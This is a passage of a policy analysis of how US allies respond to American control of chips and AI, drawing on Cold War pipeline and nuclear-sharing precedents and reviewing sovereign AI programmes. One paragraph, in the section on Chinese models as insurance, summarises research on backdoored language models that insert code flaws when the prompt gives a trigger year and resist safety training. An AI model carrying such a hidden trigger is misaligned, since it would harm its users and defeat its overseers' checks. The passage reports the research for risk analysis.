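Commercial interest better explains why the controls are limited than why they exist. The Dutch and Japanese gave up sales of their most advanced products and kept much of the rest. South Korea, with factories inside China, did the least. Dutch chip companies still court Chinese business, and in June 2026 some of them joined a delegation to China, according to a source quoted in *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* (Xu, 2026). These facts also fit a fear of entrapment, since a government trying to avoid retaliation will often choose the same restrictions as one trying to protect exports. South Korea's response to the Chip 4 is the clearest sign of fear, because joining would have committed it mainly to talks and lost it few sales.

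How much fear of abandonment explains the allies' cooperation depends on how broadly abandonment is defined. If it includes losing access to American parts and software, the foreign direct product rule works almost entirely through that fear. But this is a company's fear of losing its suppliers, and the Dutch could have it while being confident that American troops would defend them. No public evidence shows that Washington threatened to withdraw military protection from any of the three allies over chips. Washington may not have needed to state the threat, especially to Seoul, but South Korea's reluctance to cooperate suggests that it was not decisive there.

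### The pipeline dispute

The allies depended on American protection even more during the Cold War than they do now. From 1950 the United States, most of its European allies and later Japan coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. CoCom had no treaty, and each member could block a change to the common lists of restricted goods. In 1951 Congress passed a law threatening to end American aid to countries that sold the bloc forbidden goods, but no president carried out the threat. CoCom lasted until 1994, partly because Washington accepted narrower lists than it wanted.

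The largest quarrel over these controls came in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and other equipment. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies making equipment under American licences. This was an early attempt to do what the foreign direct product rule does now.

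Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to comply with the sanctions. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest friends abroad, ordered British companies to honour their contracts, and France gave the same order to an American company's French subsidiary. Washington punished several of the companies by denying them American goods and technology. Europeans also noticed that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, much as the Dutch might now notice that it allows sales of the H200 chip to China. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than promises to study the problem together, and the pipeline went ahead.

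These governments relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection against the country they were trading with, and several were preparing to host new American missiles. Despite this dependence, they refused to comply, and the alliance survived. Perhaps they refused because they correctly judged that Washington would not abandon Europe over turbines.

ASML would find it harder to follow the European turbine makers' example. They already had some of the American parts they needed, and France could supply others from its own industry. A modern lithography machine needs American components, software and years of servicing, so Washington could gradually stop ASML's production without withdrawing any troops. Even if the Dutch government ordered ASML to ignore American law, as Thatcher did with British companies, it could not supply the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego.

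## What did allies do when the United States withheld nuclear technology?

The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, and for years afterwards it refused to share with its allies the knowledge needed to make them. Britain and France built their own, and South Korea tried to. Their experience is the closest historical precedent for how allies might respond to an American lead in AI.

| Case | What Washington did | How the ally responded | What followed |
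|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–58 | Banned the sharing of nuclear information | Built atomic and hydrogen bombs | Close cooperation from 1958 |
| France, 1956–75 | Forced an end to the Suez operation and refused nuclear help | Built an independent force | American technical help in the 1970s |
| Britain, 1962 | Cancelled the Skybolt missile | Asked for a replacement | Polaris missiles |
| South Korea, 1970–76 | Withdrew almost a third of its troops | Began a secret weapons programme | Cancelled its key purchase under pressure |

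### Britain builds its own bomb

British scientists had helped develop the first atomic bombs, and Churchill and Roosevelt had secretly agreed to continue the partnership after the war. Congress ended it in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies. Andrew Brown notes that passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty. American officials worried about leaks, since Canada had just exposed a spy ring that included a British atomic scientist. They also hoped to use their monopoly to bargain with the Soviet Union.

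In October 1946, two ministers argued that Britain could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a British bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The following January, a small committee approved the bomb at its only meeting, to which the ministers in charge of spending had not been invited.

Bevin's remark suggests that he wanted the bomb for prestige. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) argues that ministers also felt vulnerable. NATO was still more than two years away, so no treaty committed the United States to defend Britain. The blog cites the official historian Margaret Gowing, who concluded that Britain had to make its own bomb to be sure of having an atomic deterrent.

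Fear of entrapment became important later. American bombers began operating from Britain in 1948, and in 1950 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington after President Truman suggested that he might use atomic weapons in Korea. The minutes of Churchill's cabinet discussions about building a hydrogen bomb in July 1954 record a worry that the United States might plunge the world into war, either by intervening unwisely in Asia or by attacking Russia first. Ministers thought the United States would listen more to an ally that had the latest weapons. They therefore hoped that a single programme would make abandonment less harmful and entrapment less likely. Snyder's trade-off makes it difficult to achieve both through promises of support alone.

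Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" by themselves, a condition that only Britain met. Britain's success was only one reason for the change. President Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act a mistake, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made Americans more interested in pooling research with their allies.

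Britain also got a consultation agreement to ease its fear of entrapment. According to *A matter of joint decision*, the British and American governments agreed in June 1958 on how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces armed with American warheads.

### France after Suez

In 1956 Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the attack and helped stop it by putting financial pressure on Britain. The Reset's *Nuclear powered sovereignty*, a commentary by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, describes the opposite lessons Britain and France drew. Britain decided it could not act safely without American support, while France wanted a nuclear force that no ally could veto.

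France had begun secret nuclear weapons work by the end of 1954, and the Suez crisis of 1956 accelerated it. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test shortly before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. The test took place in 1960.

De Gaulle gave the classic argument for an independent nuclear force when he asked Eisenhower whether he would sacrifice American cities for Paris, Brussels or Berlin. Eisenhower himself doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons for anything but its own defence, according to *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo Roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance* (2020). A patron that could lose its own cities by defending an ally has a strong reason to abandon it, even if its peacetime promises were sincere.

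The historian Gabrielle Hecht puts more emphasis on national identity. In *The Radiance of France*, she shows how engineers and officials presented nuclear technology as a way to restore French greatness after defeat and occupation. This helps explain why enthusiasm for the programme outlasted many changes of government. Fear of abandonment could also have played a part, because leaders who had watched France fall in 1940 had reason to want both status and protection.

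De Gaulle also feared entrapment. He argued in 1966 that America's wars elsewhere could draw Europe in against its will, then withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and had American bases removed from France. France combined its own bomb with refusals to cooperate, as we would expect from an ally that fears entrapment. Britain built a bomb but kept cooperating closely with the United States, which better fits a fear of abandonment.

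The United States also restricted computers that could help France design weapons. In the mid-1960s it held up the sale of the Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, to the French atomic energy commission, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The restriction was one reason de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry, in 1966. The plan largely failed to replace American computers. The company at its centre never became a serious rival to IBM and merged with a partly American-owned firm in 1976.

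France's first bomb did not bring it the access to American nuclear technology that Britain had won. The United States became more helpful only when both countries changed their policies. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes how President Nixon came to see French weapons as useful against the Soviet Union, while de Gaulle's successors wanted American technology because it would save money. By 1975 the two governments were negotiating over missile assistance, and France was asking for another powerful Control Data computer, the 7600.

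### Skybolt and Polaris

The cooperation that Britain regained in 1958 made it dependent on the United States in a new way. In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile as a weapon and arranged to buy Skybolt, a missile the Americans were developing for launch from bombers. Two years later the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled Skybolt because it was expensive and had performed badly in tests. Britain still had bombs and aircraft, but it had lost its planned means of getting past improving Soviet defences.

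McNamara had publicly criticised small national nuclear forces that summer, so some people in Britain suspected that he wanted to end theirs. President Kennedy asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. Neustadt mostly blamed misunderstanding. McNamara expected the British to ask for another missile, while the British waited for the Americans to offer one. An ally can therefore lose a vital technology even when its patron does not intend to abandon it, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

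Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the Bahamas in December 1962 and agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, except when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. Macmillan's political weakness helped him, since Kennedy did not want to bring down a friendly government. The deal gave Britain a better weapon than the one it had lost, but it still needed American missiles.

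Kennedy offered France similar terms. De Gaulle refused, and in January 1963 he vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, partly because he thought Britain was too close to the United States. Renewed access to American technology had made it harder for Britain to find partners elsewhere.

### South Korea's secret programme

South Korea's main grievance was Nixon's decision in early 1970, during the Vietnam War, to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers on its soil. Jang (2016), in *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea's Nuclear Ambitions*, argues that President Park Chung-hee sought nuclear weapons because he increasingly doubted American protection. American nuclear weapons were still in South Korea at the time, but Park could not be sure that Washington would use them or keep them there.

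To make a bomb, South Korea needed plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from used reactor fuel. It first tried to buy the technology from American and Japanese companies in January 1972, but failed because the United States objected. It then approached France and signed a contract with a French company in April 1975. South Korea said it wanted the plant for research, but American officials calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

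The Ford administration learned of South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in late 1974. President Park Chung-hee said in *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection. According to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents, Seoul repeatedly refused to cancel its planned reprocessing plant. Korean officials were especially angry that Washington accepted a much larger one in Japan. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly treated allies unequally, placing fewer limits on AI chip exports to Germany than to Poland.

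American officials looked for a way to punish the programme without increasing the fear behind it. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, proposed withdrawing a request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits if Seoul went ahead, but specifically ruled out threats to the security relationship. A less careful cable, sent a month later in Henry Kissinger's name, told the American ambassador that the question was whether South Korea would put "mutuality of interest" at risk as well as American nuclear aid (State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975)). The journalist Don Oberdorfer later reported a blunter warning from May 1976, when Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told his Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons.

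Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976. Choi and Lee think American pressure succeeded only after France stopped supporting the sale. The French president wanted American help with missiles and delayed approving the sale, while Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if it cancelled the plant. Washington had also offered South Korea more civilian nuclear aid, and President Ford had promised to keep American troops and nuclear weapons there. Because the United States combined reassurance with threats, we cannot tell how well either would have worked alone.

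Scholars also disagree about what Park wanted. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* argues that his reasons were mostly political and symbolic. Others think he planned from the start to trade the programme for firmer American promises. Fear of abandonment fits the timing best, since the work began after the troop decision, and that fear also gave Park a reason to bargain. Prestige is a weaker explanation because Park kept the programme secret for several years.

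South Korea still had a motive to seek nuclear weapons after the French contract ended. Two White House officials had warned in 1975 that stopping the plant would leave Seoul's basic incentives in place, according to Burr. The Nautilus Institute reports that Seoul suspended the weapons programme in December 1976 but that some activity continued. In 1977 President Carter announced plans to withdraw American ground troops, which gave Seoul a new reason to worry until he suspended the plans two years later.

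### When did a national programme restore access?

Britain's experience suggests that an ally can win back access by showing that it can manage alone, but France's shows that this may not be enough. The United States met South Korea's unfinished programme with threats as well as promises, probably because the programme depended on foreign suppliers and was still years from producing a weapon. Britain and France already had large nuclear establishments, and Washington had fewer ways to stop them.

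In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Lanoszka compares eight American allies and finds that alliances are less effective at preventing nuclear programmes than many people assume. The presence of American troops reassures allies most, because it gives Washington something to lose if it stays out of a war. In 1956 an unconfirmed newspaper report that American troops might leave led the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, to begin talks with France and Italy on a joint nuclear programme. Lanoszka also finds that once an ally has started a programme, its economic or technological reliance on the United States does more than other pressures to stop it.

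The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy puts more weight on threats, arguing that Washington got West Germany to give up the nuclear option by threatening to withdraw its protection. The two accounts are hard to separate, because an ally that relies on its patron for trade, reactor fuel and defence may understand what it could lose without being threatened.

Van Hooft accepts much of Lanoszka's argument but points out that several causes could explain most of these decisions. Norway and Australia seem to have given up their nuclear efforts mainly for domestic reasons. Being cut off from American technology did not by itself push allies into building a replacement. Canada took part in the wartime atomic project and had the expertise to build a bomb, but it chose to rely on American protection even though the McMahon Act applied to it too.

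### Where the comparison with AI fails

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* suggests that allies might share in American superintelligence under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. Britain's experience is a warning about that proposal, because Congress ended the sharing three years later with the McMahon Act, and most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If so, an ally needs AI across its whole economy, and one military programme would not be enough.

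A small nuclear force can deter a much stronger enemy. Each of Britain's Polaris submarines carried 16 missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile had an independent 20% chance of reaching a city. The chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, no matter how many more warheads the Soviet Union built.

An ally might use a modest AI model to defend its computers against a country with a better one. If the attacker can find 16 serious flaws, and the ally's model has an 80% chance of finding each of them first, the chance that it finds all 16 is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Missing one flaw may be enough for a cyber defence to fail, whereas a nuclear deterrent works even if only one missile gets through. A second-rate model could still keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off, so it has value as insurance even if it does little to deter anyone.

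AI models also become outdated much faster than nuclear weapons. Polaris served Britain from 1968 until the 1990s with one major upgrade, but an AI model can fall behind the frontier within months, so an ally would have to keep paying for new ones to remain a credible competitor. American nuclear cooperation resumed more than eleven years after Britain decided to build a bomb. An ally that built its own model in the hope of regaining access to American AI might have to replace it a dozen times or more over a similar period.

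Governments controlled nuclear weapons, but companies make AI models and want to sell them abroad. American firms therefore have a reason to oppose a long cut-off like the McMahon Act, which makes another one less likely. This also weakens the case for a national programme, because a government that could buy a better model from an American company has to justify paying for a worse one. An ally can also download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's continuing permission. No ally could get a bomb that way, and South Korea could not even buy the plant for making plutonium. Washington therefore gains less by withholding a model when allies can download a similar one, although the best models may not be available to download.

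Washington has less reason to punish an ally for building an AI model than for building a bomb. A South Korean bomb might have led Japan to want one and increased the danger of nuclear war, while a South Korean chatbot mainly competes with American products. That could change if American officials came to think the most capable models were too dangerous for other countries to have. They could then threaten to withhold chips from an ally, much as they threatened to withhold reactor credits from South Korea, especially if they could persuade other suppliers to withhold chips too.

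## Do these fears explain sovereign AI programmes?

Allies have also responded to the American lead by paying for sovereign AI. South Korea is funding national models, the European Union wants up to seven giant data centres, and Britain runs a state venture fund for AI start-ups. A government that feared abandonment would presumably buy technology that would still work if the United States cut off access, and would spend more once the United States gave it reason to worry.

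### What each kind of control protects against

AI users rely on a model, compute to run it, data, and applications such as office software, and controlling one of these does not secure the others.

| What the ally controls | Cut-off it guards against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A foreign company or government withdraws access, as with Fable 5 in June 2026 | The model falls behind, or the ally lacks the compute to run it |
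| Compute | A foreign cloud company suspends service, or serves its home customers first | Washington refuses to sell the next generation of chips |
| Data | A supplier locks the ally out of its own records | The ally has no good model to use them with |
| Applications | A sanctioned official loses an email account | The application runs on a foreign model or cloud |

Compute gives the broadest protection. A data centre can run a national model, a downloaded one or an American one, and its chips keep working even if the ally can't buy more. But the protection depends on who owns the data centre, since an American company operating one in Paris is still subject to US law.

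Control over data also addresses the worry that American authorities could read it. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American officials seek information from US companies even when they store it abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee such data would never reach American authorities without French approval. This is a danger to privacy more than a form of abandonment, because an agency that wants to read an ally's files has no reason to cut off the service that holds them. European policies often address both dangers, which makes their motives harder to separate.

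### National models

South Korea has made the most determined attempt by an ally to build models. The government launched its project in June 2025, initially with five teams, and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Judges eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 they dropped Naver, a large internet company, because its model used a component from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Naver had already downloaded the component and could not have lost access to it, so the decision did little to guard against a cut-off. It makes more sense as a way to preserve Korean engineers' ability to build an entire model themselves.

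The next round eliminated Motif, a start-up that had joined later (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif had scored 47 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks, while the three survivors scored 37, 35 and 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The science ministry said Motif's model was less usable. The government gives each survivor chips, apparently about 1,000, at a cost of roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

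A score of 47 would meet the 95% target only if the best model in the world scored 49 or less. For the strongest survivor to meet it, the best model would have to score 39 or less. The government has acknowledged that AI has changed dramatically since it set the target, particularly with the arrival of Claude Mythos. It still plans to choose two finalists in February, but it has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a separate frontier programme starting in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The new programme's budget is about 39 times the value of the chips the government is lending in the current round.

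Japan spreads its money across more companies. Its industry ministry started the GENIAC programme in February 2024 to help developers pay for compute. The ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 included about ¥387 billion for Japanese models, data and AI for robots, and the government has spent much more on Rapidus, a company that hopes to make advanced chips. The results so far include many models that handle Japanese well but trail the most advanced models. Officials justify the spending partly by economic security and partly by Japan's digital trade deficit, which reached roughly ¥6.7 trillion in 2024.

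France has relied on a private company, Mistral, founded in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models. The French armed forces have a contract with it, and President Macron has urged the public to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. It is probably the closest thing an ally has to a frontier developer. But when it announced its own computing service in 2025, it planned to start with 18,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

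### Data centres and start-ups

The EU is spending mainly on compute. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at about €30 billion. The EU and its members would supply €10 billion and private investors the rest, but only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened. The chips will come from American companies. The sites should start operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

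The EU's earlier spending has produced JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second European machine of its class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU.

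Canada's government promised C$2 billion for compute in its 2024 budget, divided among commercial data centres, public supercomputers and help for companies that rent computing time. Up to C$240 million went to Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, which used it to buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre that an American company, CoreWeave, runs on Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the government promised C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, most of which it had already set aside.

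Britain has funded both computing power and AI companies. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, opened in 2025. The government's Sovereign AI Unit now runs a £500 million venture fund, which offers start-ups between £1 million and £10 million and up to a million hours of chip time, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund. A million hours is equal to only about 114 chips running for a year.

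In November 2026 the fund joined a funding round of over £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer. It also invested in a defence company that month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). In June, Starmer had promised a sovereign compute strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

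These sums are small next to American spending. In February 2026 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, or nearly $1.8 billion a day, mostly in data centres and chips. The table converts each programme's funding into days of that spending, using approximate exchange rates.

| Programme | Money | Equivalent American spending |
|---|---|---|
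| EU gigafactories, including private money | €30 billion | 20 days |
| South Korea's frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won | 2 days |
| Japan's models, data and robotics, one year | ¥387 billion | 1½ days |
| Canada's 2024 compute plan | C$2 billion | 19 hours |
| Britain's venture fund | £500 million | 9 hours |

The comparison shows how unlikely these programmes are to close the gap. It is a little unfair, since the American companies serve customers all over the world and an ally does not have to match them to keep its tax offices running. The gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute, but the world's total will be about six times larger in two years if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Europe's share would then fall from roughly 5% to 2% if the gigafactories were all it added.

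### The reasons governments give

The clearest official statement of fear comes from the European Commission. In explaining the Cloud and AI Development Act it proposed on 3 June 2026, the Commission warned that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". The passage doesn't name the United States, but the reference is clear because American companies hold over 70% of Europe's cloud market.

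The European Commission's proposed act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud services would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a service is safe from foreign control, and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (WSGR Data Advisor, *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud*, 2026). It could exclude Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the most sensitive state contracts (Tolomia, *The E.U. is moving to push U.S. cloud giants out*, 2026). A senior Commission official greeted the proposals as "Tech Liberation Day!", apparently a joke about Trump's name for the day he announced his tariffs in 2025 (Lawfare).

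Even this act has other origins. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended it in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). European cloud companies also have their own grievance. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US* reports that their market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Most of that decline happened while relations with Washington were much better. The Commission's reasons also include foreign laws on data access, which it would have had to deal with even if it trusted American companies never to cut anyone off.

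Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was more direct at Davos in January 2026. He said that his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. This sounds like fear of both abandonment and entrapment, since an ally that needs a hegemon may have to take its side.

The British government justifies its programme mostly on industrial grounds. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) promises less dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains", but it dwells more on jobs and keeping the profits of British inventions in Britain. The fund's investments fit that emphasis, since a young chip designer may become valuable in ten years but could not keep a hospital's software running next month. In South Korea, Deputy Prime Minister Bae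 Kyung-hoon justified the frontier programme by citing cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems facing humanity. He may also have worried about access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but he could have given the same reasons if the company had offered it to everyone.

South Korean and Japanese officials justify sovereign AI partly on grounds of language and culture, because they want models that can handle local law and customs. This reason has weakened as American models have become fluent in Korean and Japanese, though a model that writes good Korean may still interpret a Korean lease incorrectly.

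Chip sellers have encouraged all of these motives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. In August 2025 Nvidia expected to earn over $20 billion from sovereign AI that financial year, more than double the previous year's figure. Two months later it announced plans to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. Governments probably already knew that American companies dominated AI, but Huang had an obvious interest in promoting the version of sovereignty that requires the most chips.

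### Did spending rise after the shocks?

Most of these programmes began before the events that should have frightened allies. Canada's and Japan's date from 2024. An official plan proposed Britain's Sovereign AI Unit on 13 January 2025, and the Commission announced the gigafactories on 11 February, weeks before the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Fear of a second Trump presidency may have influenced some programmes, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of the excitement about AI after ChatGPT's release.

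The Commission published its act nine days before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and Starmer announced his compute strategy four days before it, so the order was less of a turning point than it first appears. The EU did raise the number of gigafactory sites to seven before it opened the bidding in July, but Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest from bidders the previous year.

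South Korea's frontier programme is the one most likely to be a response to the events of 2026, since the plan took shape after Mythos appeared. It is unclear whether Mythos alarmed Seoul because it was so capable or because Anthropic gave it to so few. In September, Anthropic twice refused to let British testers examine new models. The same month, some British technology executives asked their government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI, some of which would probably go to them. The executives warned that the country risked losing resilience and influence, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*.

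Procurement offers better evidence of a reaction than the big programmes do. In April 2026 the Commission awarded up to €180 million in cloud contracts to European-led groups, and the Dutch government and Denmark's railway operator have made similar choices. European buyers increasingly ask who holds the encryption keys and how they could leave a supplier, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*. These questions suggest that buyers expect trouble, but few have moved much of their work so far because switching is slow and expensive.

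Public budgets take a year or more to change, so the full response to June 2026 may not show until 2027. The timing so far suggests that fear made existing programmes easier to defend, and perhaps larger, but is not why most of them exist. Fear probably matters most in the EU and Canada, which Trump has threatened with tariffs. He has also talked of acquiring Canada and Greenland, which is Danish territory. Most allies have kept cooperating with Washington on other matters. That fits a fear of abandonment better than a fear of entrapment, but it would fit equally well if the programmes were simply industrial policy.

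### Is a fallback worth the money?

An ally that only wants to get through a cut-off can prepare for much less than the cost of training a national model. It can download an open-weight model, install it on computers it controls, and occasionally test it on its most important work. As an invented example, suppose access to the best American models is worth 100 a year to an ally. A downloaded model would do 70% as well and cost 2 a year to keep ready, while a national model would do 85% as well and cost 10.

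| Fallback | Cost per year | Saved in an 18-day cut-off | Saved in a year-long cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | 2 | 3.5 | 70 |
| National model | 10 | 4.2 | 85 |

If the only danger is one interruption a year as short as the one in June, the downloaded model is worth its cost when the chance of that interruption is above 58%, and the national model never is. If the danger is a year-long cut-off, the downloaded model is worth its cost even when the chance is 3% a year. For an ally with no fallback, the national model is worth its cost at 12%. But an ally that already has the cheaper downloaded model would spend another 8 to save another 15, which makes sense only if a year-long cut-off is more likely than not.

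The example probably favours the national model too much, because the best downloadable models may well be better than anything South Korea or Japan has trained. It also leaves out the confusion of the first days, when an untested fallback would fail.

Supporters of national programmes rightly reply that companies publish open-weight models because it suits them, and can stop. If they did, an ally whose engineers had trained a large model could build a replacement, while one that had only downloaded models would be stuck with an ageing copy. Such engineers also help a government judge foreign suppliers' claims. These are reasons to keep one or two capable teams, which don't need to reach 95% of the frontier.

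The critics think even that money would do more good elsewhere. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to choose a frontier model over the national one if they have access to both. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recommends improving existing models and not paying twice for the same data. In Europe, ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that Europe cannot realistically insulate the services it needs most from foreign chips, frontier models and finance.

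Sovereign AI programmes also use money that allies could spend on other things. At $20 a month, the public share of the gigafactory budget would buy AI subscriptions for nearly 50 million Europeans for a year. If Europe's main problem is that its firms use too little AI, those subscriptions might do more for its economy than another data centre, but they would also make Europe more dependent on American AI. Investing in compute is a reasonable compromise, since a gigafactory can run American models while relations with the United States are good and switch to others if they worsen, provided that its owners plan for both.

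### Chinese models as insurance

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and allied developers already build on them, not only in South Korea. The Japanese company ABEJA adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to Japanese with support from the government's GENIAC programme. Japan's government was in effect paying to improve a Chinese model as part of its effort to rely less on other countries.

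This dependence is milder than reliance on an American model over the internet, because Beijing cannot switch off a copy that runs on Japanese computers, though it could stop Alibaba from publishing the next one. The greater concern is that a model might contain hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that a major Chinese model hides anything like this, but an ally would find it hard to rule out and would be taking that risk during a crisis.

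A Chinese fallback could make abandonment more likely. Washington might hesitate to connect its command systems to those of an ally that ran Chinese software nearby, even if the software was safe. Allies can avoid this problem by downloading models from Mistral or from American developers that publish some of their models. These may be less capable than the best Chinese models, so an ally has to decide how much performance it would give up for a fallback that Washington will accept.

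### Why a patron might resent hedging

An ally that builds a fallback while staying in the alliance is hedging. The fallback makes the ally safer but gives it less reason to support its patron. In the worked example at the start, the ally's best level of support was pA/(pA + qE), or 30/40 = 0.75. Suppose a fallback halves A, the cost of abandonment, from 100 to 50. Then pA falls to 15 while qE stays at 10, and the best level of support falls to 15/25 = 0.6.

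| Case | Support (c) | Chance of abandonment | Chance of entrapment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.75 | 1.9% | 11.3% | 7.5 |
| Fallback, and the ally reduces its support | 0.60 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 6.0 |
| Fallback, but the ally keeps up its support | 0.75 | 1.9% | 11.3% | 6.6 |
| Fallback, and the patron becomes twice as ready to leave | 0.75 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 7.5 |

The ally gains 1.5 if it reduces its support, so the fallback is worth at most 1.5 to it. The patron gets a fifth less support, although it has done nothing wrong, and loses some of its power to threaten the ally.

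An ally could reassure its patron by promising to be as helpful as before, and would still keep more than half of the gain. But the patron has reason to doubt this promise, because the ally would do better by breaking it. If the patron responds by becoming twice as ready to desert an unhelpful ally (p rises from 0.3 to 0.6), the ally's loss returns to 7.5, and it has also paid for the fallback.

An AI programme would reduce A by less than half. A national model would not replace American troops or nuclear weapons, so an ally like South Korea would still face most of the cost of abandonment. It would therefore withdraw much less support than if A were halved, and a patron that understood this would have little to resent.

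### What Washington has objected to

The United States has objected to some of its allies' sovereignty policies. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the Cloud Act and to raise procurement rules with their host governments by 19 December. In his cable, he said that France's security certificate for cloud services and the EU's proposed act shut American companies out of sensitive work. It was at least the fourth time in a year that he had ordered diplomats to fight efforts to regulate, criticise or replace American technology companies, according to a Reuters story carried by EUalive.

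American business groups have complained too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the act discriminatory on the day it appeared (Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The US Chamber of Commerce linked the issue to defence, arguing that keeping American firms out of sensitive cloud work undermines the partnership on which transatlantic security depends (Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*). This is close to the resentment the formula predicts, but it came from a business group, and Rubio's cable, as reported, was about lost markets.

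Washington's threats have mostly concerned related disputes. In December 2025 the US trade representative listed Mistral among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American firms. In July 2026 Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices over fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

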